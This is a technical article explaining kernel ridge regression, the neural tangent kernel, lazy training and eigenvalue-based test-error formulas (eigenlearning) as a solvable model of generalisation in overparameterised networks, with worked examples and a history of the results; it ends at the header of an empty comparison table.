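# Kernel ridge regression as a solvable model of generalisation in overparameterised neural networks

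## Kernel ridge regression and how wide networks reduce to it

Kernel ridge regression fits data by choosing the function that minimises the sum of the squared error on the training examples and a penalty on complexity. One line of linear algebra gives the solution. Since 2018 theorists have also used it as a model of neural networks, because a very wide network trained under certain conditions computes the same function. They can calculate kernel ridge regression's average error on new data with pen and paper, which nobody can do for neural networks in general.

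A solvable model could help explain why overparameterised networks, which have more adjustable parameters than training examples, often do well on examples outside the training set. Such networks can fit any set of labels, including wrong ones, and textbook statistics predicts that networks this flexible will do badly on new examples.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that a network able to memorise random labels can still generalise well when trained on real ones. They trained a convolutional network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Without weight decay or data augmentation, the network classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained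 the same network in the same way, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about chance. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the network still fitted all of them and test error rose steadily with the fraction, which suggests that it learned from the remaining signal while memorising the corrupted labels.

The random-label run is a problem for the older theory, which usually bounds test error using the richness of the set of functions that a model can represent. One common measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is how well, on average, the best function in the set matches random ±1 labels. For a network that fits random labels perfectly, it is about 1, the maximum, so the bound allows any test error. The architecture and training algorithm were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the good result by itself. *Benign interpolation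 and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the problem by noting that the method generalises even though the set of functions is not simple.

Kernel methods, like neural networks, can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, trained kernel methods to zero error on six real datasets and two synthetic ones. The fitted functions predicted well, even with a great deal of added label noise. One of the kernels took about twice as many passes through the data to fit purely random labels as to fit the true ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces the harmless fitting of noise with simple linear models. Both kinds of model have exact solutions, so they are a sensible place to start studying why this happens.

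### The closed-form solution

A kernel is a function K(x, x') that measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features, K(x, x') = Φ(x) · Φ(x'). The features Φ(x) are a possibly infinite list of numbers computed from x. For example, the widely used Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Each kernel comes with a space of functions, namely all those of the form f(x) = w · Φ(x) for a weight vector w of finite length. Mathematicians call it a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The kernel norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest w that produces f, so a function has a large norm if it puts heavy weights on features that are weak. Kernel ridge regression minimises

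Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + δ‖f‖²

over this space, where (xᵢ, yᵢ) are the n training examples and δ is the ridge parameter. Many papers write λ for δ, and some divide the sum by n, which changes the scale of δ.

The space may have infinitely many dimensions, but the answer always lies in a small corner of it. Split w into a part built from the training feature vectors Φ(x₁), …, Φ(xₙ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has no effect on any fitted value, because its inner product with every Φ(xᵢ) is zero. It only adds length, so the best w has none of it. Hence w = Σᵢ cᵢΦ(xᵢ), and the fitted function is a sum over training points, f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ). Write K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training points, y for the vector of labels and c for the vector of coefficients. The quantity to minimise becomes |y − Kc|² + δ c · Kc, and setting its gradient to zero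 gives c = (K + δI)⁻¹y. With k(x) for the row of kernel values between x and the training points, the solution is

f(x) = k(x)(K + δI)⁻¹y.

The features have dropped out. However many there are, the computation needs only kernel values.

An example with two training points shows how the formula behaves. The kernel matrix is K = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] and the labels are y = (1, 0). The test point has kernel values (0.8, 0.3) with the two training points, so it is closer to the one labelled 1.

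| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients c | (1.333, −0.667) | (0.75, −0.25) |
| Fitted values at the training points | (1, 0) | (0.625, 0.125) |
| Squared norm of f | 1.333 | 0.4375 |
| Prediction at the test point | 0.867 | 0.525 |

Without a ridge parameter, the function fits both labels exactly. With δ = 0.5, its errors are 0.375 and −0.125, each δ times the corresponding coefficient, but its squared norm drops to a third of its value without the ridge.

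The case δ = 0, ridgeless regression, matters most for neural networks. Infinitely many functions in a rich space fit the training labels exactly, and the formula returns the one with the smallest norm, by the same splitting argument as before. Minimising the norm also determines the function's values away from the training points. Suppose the test point above also has K(x, x) = 1. Among functions that fit both labels and equal 0 at the test point, the smallest squared norm is 3.5, compared with 1.333 without that last condition. A point that resembles an example labelled 1 gets a value near 1 because values far from 1 require a larger norm.

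Gradient descent finds this function without an explicit constraint. On a linear model, each step changes w by a linear combination of the training feature vectors. If w starts at zero, it never acquires a component perpendicular to these vectors, so if training reaches zero error, it stops at the smallest-norm solution. Belkin and colleagues also note that if w starts with a perpendicular component, training never removes it.

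The norm can rank functions under one kernel, but it is no guide to which kernel to use. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, exactly and with no ridge, and got a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the error fell to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gave 46% error, and the same kind of exact fit on top of a network of 32,000 random filters gave 17%. The norm also gives poor bounds on the error. Belkin and colleagues proved that with smooth kernels and noisy labels, the norm needed to fit the data grows almost exponentially with the number of examples. Bounds that depend on the norm therefore become useless in cases where the method still works, so a useful theory has to predict the error more directly.

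### Eigenmodes

To do that, one needs to know which functions a kernel makes cheap, and this depends on where the data lie. For a given distribution of inputs, an eigenmode of the kernel is a function φᵢ that averaging against the kernel merely rescales:

E[K(x, x')φᵢ(x')] = λᵢφᵢ(x),

where the average runs over x' and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. The eigenmodes are orthogonal, and the usual convention gives each a mean square of 1. Together they rebuild the kernel, K(x, x') = Σᵢ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x'), which amounts to saying that the features are the functions √λᵢ φᵢ. A function f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ then has squared norm Σᵢ vᵢ²/λᵢ. An eigenmode with a small eigenvalue is expensive.

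In the standard example, inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between two points. The eigenmodes are the sines and cosines that fit a whole number of cycles into the circle. For a smooth kernel, the eigenvalues fall as the number of cycles grows. If they fall as one over the square of that number, a wave with ten cycles has a hundred times the squared norm of a wave of the same height with one cycle. The smallest-norm function through a set of points therefore uses waves with few cycles as far as possible.

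*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) works out the same result on a sphere in d dimensions, with polynomials in place of waves. All the eigenmodes of degree m share one eigenvalue, and in high dimension there are roughly dᵐ/m! of them. This holds for every kernel that rotations leave unchanged, including the kernels of ordinary fully connected networks.

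Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give a version that needs no kernel vocabulary. They fit noisy samples of a curve with the first p Legendre polynomials, a standard orthogonal family on the interval from −1 to 1. In their usual form, these polynomials have smaller mean squares at higher degrees. With inputs spread evenly over the interval, the mean square is 1 for the constant and 1/21 for the polynomial of degree ten, and these mean squares are the eigenvalues. With more polynomials than samples, gradient descent from zero fits the data mainly with low degrees and uses high degrees sparingly, to fit what is left over. Lavie and colleagues found that p needed careful tuning when it was below the number of samples, but that almost any p well above that number worked.

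### From a wide network to its kernel

None of this yet involves a network that trains all its layers. The link goes through a Taylor expansion. Let f(x; θ) be the output of a network, where θ collects all its weights, and let θ₀ be their random starting values. As long as training moves the weights only a little,

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though as nonlinear in x as the network ever was. It is a linear model with features ∇f(x; θ₀), and these features depend on the starting weights alone. Their inner product

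K(x, x') = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x'; θ₀)

is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. It measures how much a small training step that raises the output at x' also raises it at x.

Now train the linearised network by gradient descent with very small steps on half the sum of squared errors. The weights move at the rate −Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ; θ₀). Multiplying by the features at x turns this into a statement about outputs:

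df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

On the training inputs this is a linear differential equation with a constant matrix. If f₀ is the vector of starting outputs there, the outputs at time t are

fₜ = y + e^(−Kt)(f₀ − y),

so the error along each eigenvector of K dies away exponentially, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue. At any other input,

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀).

As t grows, the exponential vanishes. If the network's output was zero everywhere at the start, its prediction converges to k(x)K⁻¹y, the ridgeless solution with the NTK as its kernel. Minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of δ times the squared distance between θ and θ₀, with δ positive, gives kernel ridge regression with that δ.

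The doubtful step is the first one. Why should the weights move so little that the expansion holds all the way to zero error? Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons,

f(x; θ) = (1/√N) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ · x),

where σ is the activation function. Each derivative carries a factor 1/√N, so training moves each weight by an amount of order 1/√N. There are N neurons, each moving by 1/√N and acting on the output with strength 1/√N, and the total change in the output is of order one. The response of any single neuron, however, shifts by only about 1/√N, and the features shift with it. In a wide enough network the output can travel all the way to the labels while the features stay practically where they were.

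Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the layers of a fully connected network of any depth widen, the NTK at the start of training tends to a deterministic kernel and stays constant during training. This kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. In an experiment with inputs on a circle, the NTK of a four-layer network grew visibly over 200 steps with 500 neurons per hidden layer, but barely changed with 10,000. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that the gap between a network and its linearisation shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. In their measurements, the change in the kernel shrank at a rate closer to one over the width. They also trained a residual network, a common design for images, with 1,024 channels in each layer on all of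 CIFAR-10, and its outputs and accuracy closely matched those of its linearisation.

### The conditions, and what fails without them

The argument used five assumptions, which fail in different ways: large width with the standard scaling, small steps, squared loss, long training and a starting output of zero.

A network of finite width departs from the infinite-width prediction because its starting kernel depends on the random draw of the weights and because the kernel then drifts during training. Lee and colleagues found that the drift is the smaller source of error, so the kernel computed from a network's actual starting weights predicts that network better than the infinite-width formula does. The width needed depends on the data. The theory holds the number of examples fixed while the width goes to infinity, and at a given width the gap between network and kernel grew with the size of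 the dataset. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a sufficient condition that explains part of this. It requires that the faster the features change as the weights move, the less the weights need to move during training and the better separated the training points are in feature space. Two nearly identical inputs with different labels make both requirements harder to meet. The factor 1/√N matters as much as the size of N, because with 1/N in its place the network's features keep changing during training even at infinite width.

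The step size has an upper limit. In the two-point example, the matrix K has eigenvalue 1.5 along (1, 1) and 0.5 along (1, −1). A gradient step of size η multiplies the error along (1, 1) by 1 − 1.5η, so this error grows with every step if η is above 4/3. The theorem of Lee and colleagues requires a smaller step, below 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which gives a limit of 1 here. A real network trained with larger steps may still converge, but possibly far from θ₀, where the expansion no longer describes it.

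Squared loss made the differential equation linear, but it matters less for the function reached at the end of training. Belkin and colleagues point out that a fixed-kernel model reaches the same interpolating function under any strictly convex loss that is smallest exactly at the label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no such minimum because it keeps falling as the outputs grow. Lee and colleagues saw some outputs grow indefinitely late in training under cross-entropy. If the network and its linearisation had already diverged by then, the gap grew much larger.

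Training time matters because the error shrinks slowly along some directions. At t = 2 in the two-point example, 5% of the error along (1, 1) and 37% of the error along (1, −1) remain. The outputs at the training points are 0.79 and 0.16, and the prediction at the test point is 0.66, which will rise to 0.867 with further training. Early stopping thus acts much like a ridge parameter. For the training error to eventually reach zero, K must also be invertible. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is for distinct inputs on a sphere if the network has a hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial.

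The condition on the starting output is the easiest to overlook. An ordinary random network does not output zero, and the formula for long training then has an extra term, f₀(x) − k(x)K⁻¹f₀. This is a random function that is zero at every training point but generally not elsewhere. If the network in the example starts with outputs 0.2 and −0.1 at the training points and 0.4 at the test point, it ends up fitting both labels perfectly but predicting 1.08 at the test point instead of 0.867. The extra term averages to zero over many random starts, so ridgeless regression describes the average of many trained networks even where it does not match any individual one. For a single network, one can remove the term by subtracting the starting output f(x; θ₀) from the model, or by building the network from two identical halves with opposite output weights, so that their outputs cancel at the start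 but not once training begins.

### Lazy training

Features can also stay fixed without great width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any smooth model behaves like its linearisation if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor α. They called this lazy training because the parameters barely move.

The one-parameter model f(w) = α(w² − 1) shows the mechanism. It starts at w = 1, where its output is zero, and is trained towards the label 1, which it fits when w² reaches 1 + 1/α. Its tangent kernel is the square of its derivative, 4α²w², so the kernel grows by a factor of 1 + 1/α during training. With α = 100 the kernel changes by 1%, and the model is effectively linear. With α = 0.1 the kernel grows elevenfold, although the model fits the label exactly in both cases.

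For the general case, Chizat and colleagues derive a ratio that equals the distance from the starting output to the labels, times the curvature of the model in its parameters, divided by the square of its slope. Training is lazy when this ratio is far below 1. Multiplying the model's output by α multiplies the curvature by α and the squared slope by α², so the ratio falls as 1/α as long as the starting output stays near zero. Wide networks still change their features when their output is scaled by 1/N, where N is the width. The standard factor 1/√N is √N times as large, so widening a network under the standard scaling amounts to increasing α.

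In the lazy regime, the NTK stays fixed and the results for kernel ridge regression apply. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the hidden activations adapt to the data and the NTK changes with them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) repeats an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which changing the output factor moves a network between the regimes. A network of 200 neurons is trained to match a network of three. With an output factor of 0.1, the larger network's weight vectors grow and cluster around the directions of the three neurons. With a factor of 30, they barely move, but the training error still falls.

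To test whether practical networks train in the lazy regime, Chizat and colleagues took a standard convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and raised α from 1 to ten million. Test accuracy fell markedly and then levelled off, as one would expect if the network had reached its linearised limit. They also compared two standard designs, both widened, which scored 89.7% and 91.0% in ordinary training but 61.7% and 56.7% in lazy training. This gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their own training data, because the smallest eigenvalues of their kernels were so small that training stalled before reaching the interpolating solution that the theory describes. Chizat and colleagues also mention a linearised network of special design that reached 77.4%. Their experiments on synthetic data are cleaner evidence. With a three-neuron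 target in 100 dimensions, the test error of networks with the 1/√N scaling grew large as N increased, while with the 1/N scaling it stayed close to zero.

They concluded that laziness is unlikely to account for the success of neural networks on hard tasks in ordinary training, which starts from random weights. Fine-tuning a language model, however, starts from weights shaped by earlier training, and Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that it runs close to the linearised regime.

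### Training only the last layer

There is a blunter way to hold the features fixed, which is to leave the hidden layers at their random starting values and train only the last layer. The result is a random-features model. It is exactly linear in the weights that move, at any width, so it needs no Taylor expansion. Its kernel is the inner product of the hidden activations. For one wide hidden layer this is

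E[σ(w · x)σ(w · x')],

an average over the random weights w of a single neuron.

The NTK adds to this term a second one for the movement of the hidden weights, (x · x')E[σ'(w · x)σ'(w · x')], where σ' is the derivative of the activation function and the output weights have variance 1. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues build up the NTK layer by layer from the same two kinds of term. The second term is substantial. With d-dimensional inputs there are d hidden weights for every output weight, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari remark that training the hidden layer alone, in the linear approximation, gives nearly the same result as training both layers.

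The two kernels also differ in whether they have a Bayesian interpretation. If only the last layer of an infinitely wide network trains, networks trained from different random starts are samples from an exact Bayesian posterior, the distribution over functions obtained by starting from random networks and conditioning on the training labels. Lee and colleagues showed that when all the layers train, the outputs still have a Gaussian distribution, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. They trained 100 networks of width 8,192 and compared the spread of the outputs with both formulas. The spread matched the NTK prediction, while the last-layer prediction was similar but visibly off.

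For the common activation function σ(z) = max(z, 0), both terms have simple formulas when the inputs have length one and the random weights are standard Gaussian. Each term is 0.5 when the angle between the inputs is zero. At 60 degrees the last-layer term is 0.30 and the hidden-layer term is 0.17, and at 90 degrees they are 0.16 and 0. The last-layer kernel at 60 degrees is 0.61 times its value at zero angle, while the NTK is 0.47 times its value at zero angle. Unlike the last-layer kernel, the NTK also has a sharp peak at zero angle.

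On the circle, that peak shows up in the eigenvalues. Both kernels have sines and cosines as their eigenmodes. Without bias terms, both give eigenvalue zero to waves with an odd number of cycles greater than one. For the other waves, the eigenvalue at m cycles falls off as 1/m² for the NTK and as 1/m⁴ for the last-layer kernel, so a network that trains all its layers learns fast waves much more easily, even when no single neuron's weights change appreciably.

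## How the test error follows from the kernel's eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of a kernel determine which functions are easy to fit, and they largely determine the test error. One can predict the average test error of kernel ridge regression without training a model, using a simple calculation from the eigenvalues, the number of training examples n, the ridge parameter δ, the amount of noise in the labels and the weight of the target function in each eigenmode.

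### The formula

Let the training labels be the values of a target function f = Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ at randomly drawn inputs, plus independent noise with variance ε². The calculation starts with one number, the effective regularisation κ, which is the positive solution of

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

The right-hand side shrinks as κ grows, so the equation has only one solution, which is easy to compute numerically. More data lowers κ, and a larger ridge parameter raises it.

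Each eigenmode then has a learnability,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

which lies between 0 and 1. This is the fraction of the mode that regression recovers on average: if the target contains vᵢφᵢ, the learned function contains Lᵢvᵢφᵢ, averaged over training sets. Regression recovers modes with eigenvalues far above κ almost completely and misses most of those far below it. A mode whose eigenvalue equals κ comes out at half its true size.

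The last ingredient is the overfitting coefficient,

E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²),

and the average test error is

E₀ × [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²].

This is the error against noisy test labels. Subtracting ε² gives the error against the true target function, which some papers report instead.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) wrote the equations in this form in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, though others had found equivalent ones earlier. The equations are approximations, which *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) describes as exact only in an idealised limit but reliable in practice.

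The expression in square brackets is the bias, counting the noise in the test labels as part of it. It is the error that would remain after averaging the learned function over many training sets. The rest of the test error, (E₀ − 1) times the bracket, is the variance, which comes from differences between training sets. The ratio of variance to bias is therefore E₀ − 1, which is the same for every target function because it depends only on the kernel, the data distribution, n and δ.

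If the target is zero and the labels are pure noise with variance 1, the bracket equals 1 and the test error is E₀. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1, so E₀ is the factor by which fitting noise increases the test error. Noise of variance ε² has exactly the same effect on the test error as a target component with squared weight ε² in a mode that the kernel cannot learn at all.

### An example with 1,600 eigenmodes

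Suppose a kernel has 100 modes with eigenvalue 0.9, 400 with eigenvalue 0.1 and 1,100 with eigenvalue 1/90, and there are 400 training examples and no ridge. Then κ = 0.1, which gives the three groups of modes learnabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The learnabilities sum to the number of training examples, as they must, since 100 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.5 + 1,100 × 0.1 = 400. The squared learnabilities sum to 81 + 100 + 11 = 192, so E₀ = 400/(400 − 192) ≈ 1.92.

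The table gives the test error for a noiseless target that consists of a single eigenmode with mean square 1.

| Eigenvalue of the target mode | Learnability | Bias | Variance | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1/90 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.56 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1 in each case. Regression does worse than that when the target is one of the weakest modes, even though every training label is correct. On average it recovers only a tenth of the mode, but it still has to fit all 400 labels. Simon and colleagues also derived the variance of each learned coefficient, which is Lᵢ²/n times the test error. Here the variances total 0.75, with 0.32 in the 100 strongest modes, 0.39 in the 400 middle ones and only 0.04 in the 1,100 weakest. The regression therefore fits the labels mostly with stronger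 modes that the target does not contain, and these add up to the wrong values away from the training points.

In this example, training on a single mode gives a higher test error than not training when the mode's learnability L is below 0.28, because (1 − L)² then exceeds 1/E₀.

For a target that mixes modes, the test error is the sum of the modes' errors, weighted by their squared coefficients. If 90% of the target's mean square lies in the strongest modes and 10% in the weakest, the test error is 0.9 × 0.019 + 0.1 × 1.56 = 0.17, and about 90% of that error comes from the weakest modes. Label noise with variance 0.1 adds another 0.19.

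One can also bound κ without solving the equation. Simon and colleagues proved that, for any ℓ smaller than n, κ is at most the sum of the ridge parameter and all eigenvalues after the ℓ largest, divided by n − ℓ. In the example, ℓ = 100 gives an upper bound of 0.17. A similar lower bound, which uses the smallest eigenvalue, is 0.03.

### The conservation law

The learnabilities in the example add up to 400, the number of training examples. The equation for κ guarantees this when δ = 0, and it holds even without the approximation behind that equation.

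Learnability can also be defined without κ. Suppose the regression is trained on the values of a function g with mean square 1. The learnability of g on this training set is the inner product of g and the learned function, which is the average of their product over the input distribution. For an eigenmode, this is the fraction that the regression recovers. Simon and colleagues proved that the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal functions of this kind add up to exactly n when δ = 0, and to less than n when δ is positive.

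This holds for each training set whose kernel matrix is invertible, and therefore also on average. The test-error formula requires a large-n limit and an assumption about the distribution of the data, but this result requires neither.

The proof starts from the fact that regression is a linear map from the target function to the learned function. The total learnability is the trace of this map, which is the same in every basis. It equals the trace of K(K + δI)⁻¹, where K is the n × n kernel matrix. Without a ridge (δ = 0), this is the trace of the identity matrix, which is n. With a ridge, each eigenvalue k of K contributes k/(k + δ) instead of 1. The two-point kernel matrix from the previous section has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so its total learnability is 2 without a ridge and 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 with δ = 0.5.

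Simon and colleagues illustrated the law on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten eigenmodes in turn as the target. The ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for regression with the NTKs of several architectures, and approximately for wide networks trained by gradient descent.

No kernel can therefore learn every function well. The test error for a function g with mean square 1 is at least (1 − L)², where L is its average learnability. With 1,600 orthogonal functions and 400 examples, the mean of L across the functions is at most 0.25 for any kernel, so their mean test error is at least 0.75² ≈ 0.56. Simon and colleagues also proved that raising one eigenvalue never lowers the learnability of its own mode and never raises that of any other. They describe this as the modes competing for a fixed supply of learnability.

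The law fixes total learnability but not total error, so some kernels have a lower average error than others. If all 1,600 eigenvalues are equal, every learnability is 0.25, E₀ is 4/3, and the test error is 0.75 for every target. The uneven kernel in the example has an average error of 1.19 over its 1,600 modes. Equal eigenvalues are the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the target. An uneven kernel does better only when most of the target lies in the strong modes, and its error in the example is then 0.019 instead of 0.75.

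The conservation law resembles Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning algorithms perform at chance level when averaged over all possible target functions. Almost all of those functions are structureless, so the theorem is rarely informative about practical problems. The conservation law instead averages over a single basis, which one can choose to contain the functions of interest.

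### Deriving the formula

Physicists and statisticians first derived the test-error formula using technically demanding methods. Simon and colleagues derive it using mainly linear algebra and the conservation law. They start with no noise and no ridge, and add both at the end.

Write pᵢ for the vector of values that mode i takes at the n training inputs. The kernel matrix is then K = Σᵢ λᵢpᵢpᵢᵀ, and the vector of labels is Σⱼ vⱼpⱼ. Substituting these into the closed-form solution gives the coefficient of mode i in the learned function as

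Σⱼ Tᵢⱼvⱼ, where Tᵢⱼ = λᵢ pᵢ · K⁻¹pⱼ.

The prediction is therefore linear in the target, and the matrix T depends only on the kernel and the training inputs. The diagonal entries of T are the learnabilities on this training set. Each off-diagonal entry Tᵢⱼ measures leakage, the amount of mode i that appears in the learned function because the target contains mode j. Leakage occurs because two functions that are orthogonal over the whole distribution may not be orthogonal on a small set of training points.

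Averaging T over training sets requires the distribution of the vectors pᵢ. The derivation's main approximation, the Gaussian-features assumption, replaces all the entries of these vectors with independent Gaussian random numbers with variance 1. This discards everything about the eigenmodes except their eigenvalues. In *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, Sollich and Halees used an exactly solvable case to show that the accuracy of any approximation based on the eigenvalues alone is limited in principle.

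With Gaussian vectors, the average leakage is zero. The kernel matrix depends on pᵢ only through the product pᵢpᵢᵀ, so flipping the sign of pᵢ leaves the matrix unchanged. The flip does reverse the sign of Tᵢⱼ. Both signs of pᵢ are equally likely, so the average of Tᵢⱼ equals its own negative. The average of T is therefore diagonal, so on average regression rescales each mode without mixing it with the others.

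The next task is to find the diagonal entries. Let A be the kernel matrix with mode i removed, A = K − λᵢpᵢpᵢᵀ, and let a = pᵢ · A⁻¹pᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for the inverse of a matrix after a change of this kind, gives

Tᵢᵢ = λᵢa/(1 + λᵢa) = λᵢ/(λᵢ + 1/a).

This already has the form of the learnability, with 1/a in place of κ. It remains to show that 1/a is nearly the same for every training set and every mode. Simon and colleagues argue without proof that learnability, like test error, varies little between large training sets, and they confirm this in experiments. For the modes, they imagine adding to A a new mode with eigenvalue λᵢ but fresh random values. One extra mode among hundreds hardly changes a. The matrix now has the complete list of eigenvalues again, and pᵢ is a random vector unrelated to the matrix, so the average no longer depends on which mode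 was removed. Physicists call this kind of reasoning the cavity method.

Hence Tᵢᵢ is close to λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where the constant κ is the same for every i. By the conservation law, the diagonal entries add up to n, so κ solves Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n.

That gives the bias. The variance requires the average square of the leakage, which comes from the same result by differentiation. Let Zᵢⱼ = pᵢ · K⁻¹pⱼ, so that Tᵢⱼ = λᵢZᵢⱼ. When λⱼ increases, Zᵢᵢ changes at the rate −Zᵢⱼ². The average of Zᵢᵢ is 1/(λᵢ + κ), and for j ≠ i this depends on λⱼ only through κ. The average of Zᵢⱼ² is therefore the derivative of κ with respect to λⱼ, divided by (λᵢ + κ)². Differentiating the equation for κ shows that this derivative is (1 − Lⱼ)²/(n − Σₖ Lₖ²), so the average of Tᵢⱼ² is

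Lᵢ²(1 − Lⱼ)²/(n − Σₖ Lₖ²).

For a target that consists of mode j alone, with coefficient 1, the variance is the sum of this expression over all i. (The fluctuation of Tⱼⱼ itself is only one small term among many.) Adding the bias (1 − Lⱼ)² gives

(1 − Lⱼ)² × [1 + Σᵢ Lᵢ²/(n − Σₖ Lₖ²)] = E₀(1 − Lⱼ)².

For a target with several modes, the cross terms average to zero by the same sign-flipping argument, and the contributions simply add.

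Noise can be treated as an extra mode with eigenvalue zero because, under the Gaussian assumption, such a mode's values at the training points are indistinguishable from random noise. Its learnability is zero, so it adds ε² to the bracket. The ridge δ can be treated as an increase of δ/M in every eigenvalue, where M is the number of modes and is much larger than n. The increases add (δ/M)Σᵢ pᵢpᵢᵀ to the kernel matrix. This term is close to δI because the average of pᵢpᵢᵀ over the M random vectors is close to the identity. Together, the increases add M × (δ/M)/κ = δ/κ to the sum of learnabilities, which is the last term in the equation for κ.

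That equation still defines κ only implicitly. Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, criticise earlier formulas of this kind as hard to interpret for that reason, and also object to the Gaussian assumption. The first criticism seems weaker now that every quantity can be written in terms of learnabilities. For δ = 0, Simon and colleagues also found an explicit approximation to κ. They used the fact that learnability has the same mathematical form as the chance that a particle occupies an energy level in a gas of n non-interacting fermions. The approximation is the sum of the products of all sets of n eigenvalues, divided by the same sum for sets of n − 1. With 1,600 equal eigenvalues and 400 examples, it gives a κ of 3.0025 times the eigenvalue, while the implicit equation gives exactly 3 times.

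### Who found it, and how

The formula predates the theory of wide networks. It comes from work on Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method that treats the target as a random function whose covariance is the kernel. The method's mean prediction is the kernel ridge regression solution, with δ equal to the assumed noise variance.

Sollich (1999), in *Learning curves for Gaussian processes*, studied the case in which these assumptions are true, so the target is drawn from the assumed distribution. Sollich calculated how the error changes when one more example is added. The exact change is a ratio of two random quantities, which is hard to average, so Sollich averaged the numerator and denominator separately. Treating n as a continuous variable then gave a partial differential equation whose solution satisfies the equation for κ. In this case, vᵢ² equals λᵢ on average and ε² equals δ, so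 the full formula simplifies to a test error of nκ, including the label noise. For the 1,600-mode kernel, this gives an error of 40 for a target whose mean square is 142.

The alternative at the time was to bound the error from above and below, but the best general bounds differed by a factor of 10 to 100. In simulations with one-dimensional inputs and a noise variance of 0.1, Sollich could not distinguish the approximation from the true learning curve. With much less noise, the approximation still had the right overall shape.

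Two years later, Sollich (2001), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*, allowed the target's eigenvalues and noise level to differ from those the method assumes, although the eigenmodes still had to be the same. The same differential equation, with one more auxiliary parameter, gave a result that rearranges into the modern formula without the test noise. Sollich also checked this result with an independent calculation for inputs that are long strings of +1s and −1s, and found that the approximation becomes exact as the strings grow longer.

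Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) connected the result to neural networks by applying the formula to the NTK in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. They derived the formula for noiseless targets of any form using both Sollich's method and the replica method of statistical physics, and the two derivations gave the same learning curves. The replica method handles a difficult average over random data by computing it for several identical copies of the system and then extending the answer to zero copies, a step that usually lacks a proof.

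Bordelon and colleagues also split the error into one term per eigenmode, E₀(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ², which they called the error in that mode. They warned that the term's dependence on vᵢ alone might be an artefact of their approximation. The leakage calculation supports this warning. The term is the total error that mode i in the target causes, and in the 1,600-mode example almost half of that error is in the coefficients of other modes.

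Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the replica calculation to noisy labels and to targets that the kernel cannot express. They also derived the average learned function and split the test error into bias and variance. Their result formally holds as the number of examples goes to infinity, but they found that it described average learning curves well even with only a few examples.

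In the same year, Jacot, Simsek and colleagues (2020) derived the formula using random matrix theory in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*. They called κ the signal capture threshold because it separates the components of the target that regression captures from those it misses. They used κ to estimate the test error from the training data alone. They also bounded the error of the approximation under the Gaussian assumption, but Simon and colleagues point out that these bounds become infinite as the ridge goes to zero, the case that corresponds to a fully trained wide network.

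*The Eigenlearning Framework* followed in 2021. It introduced the conservation law, which it used to determine κ in place of the replica and random-matrix calculations.

The papers use different symbols and conventions, which makes them harder to compare than they should be. The table translates them.

| Paper | Symbol for δ | Expression for κ | Test error includes label noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
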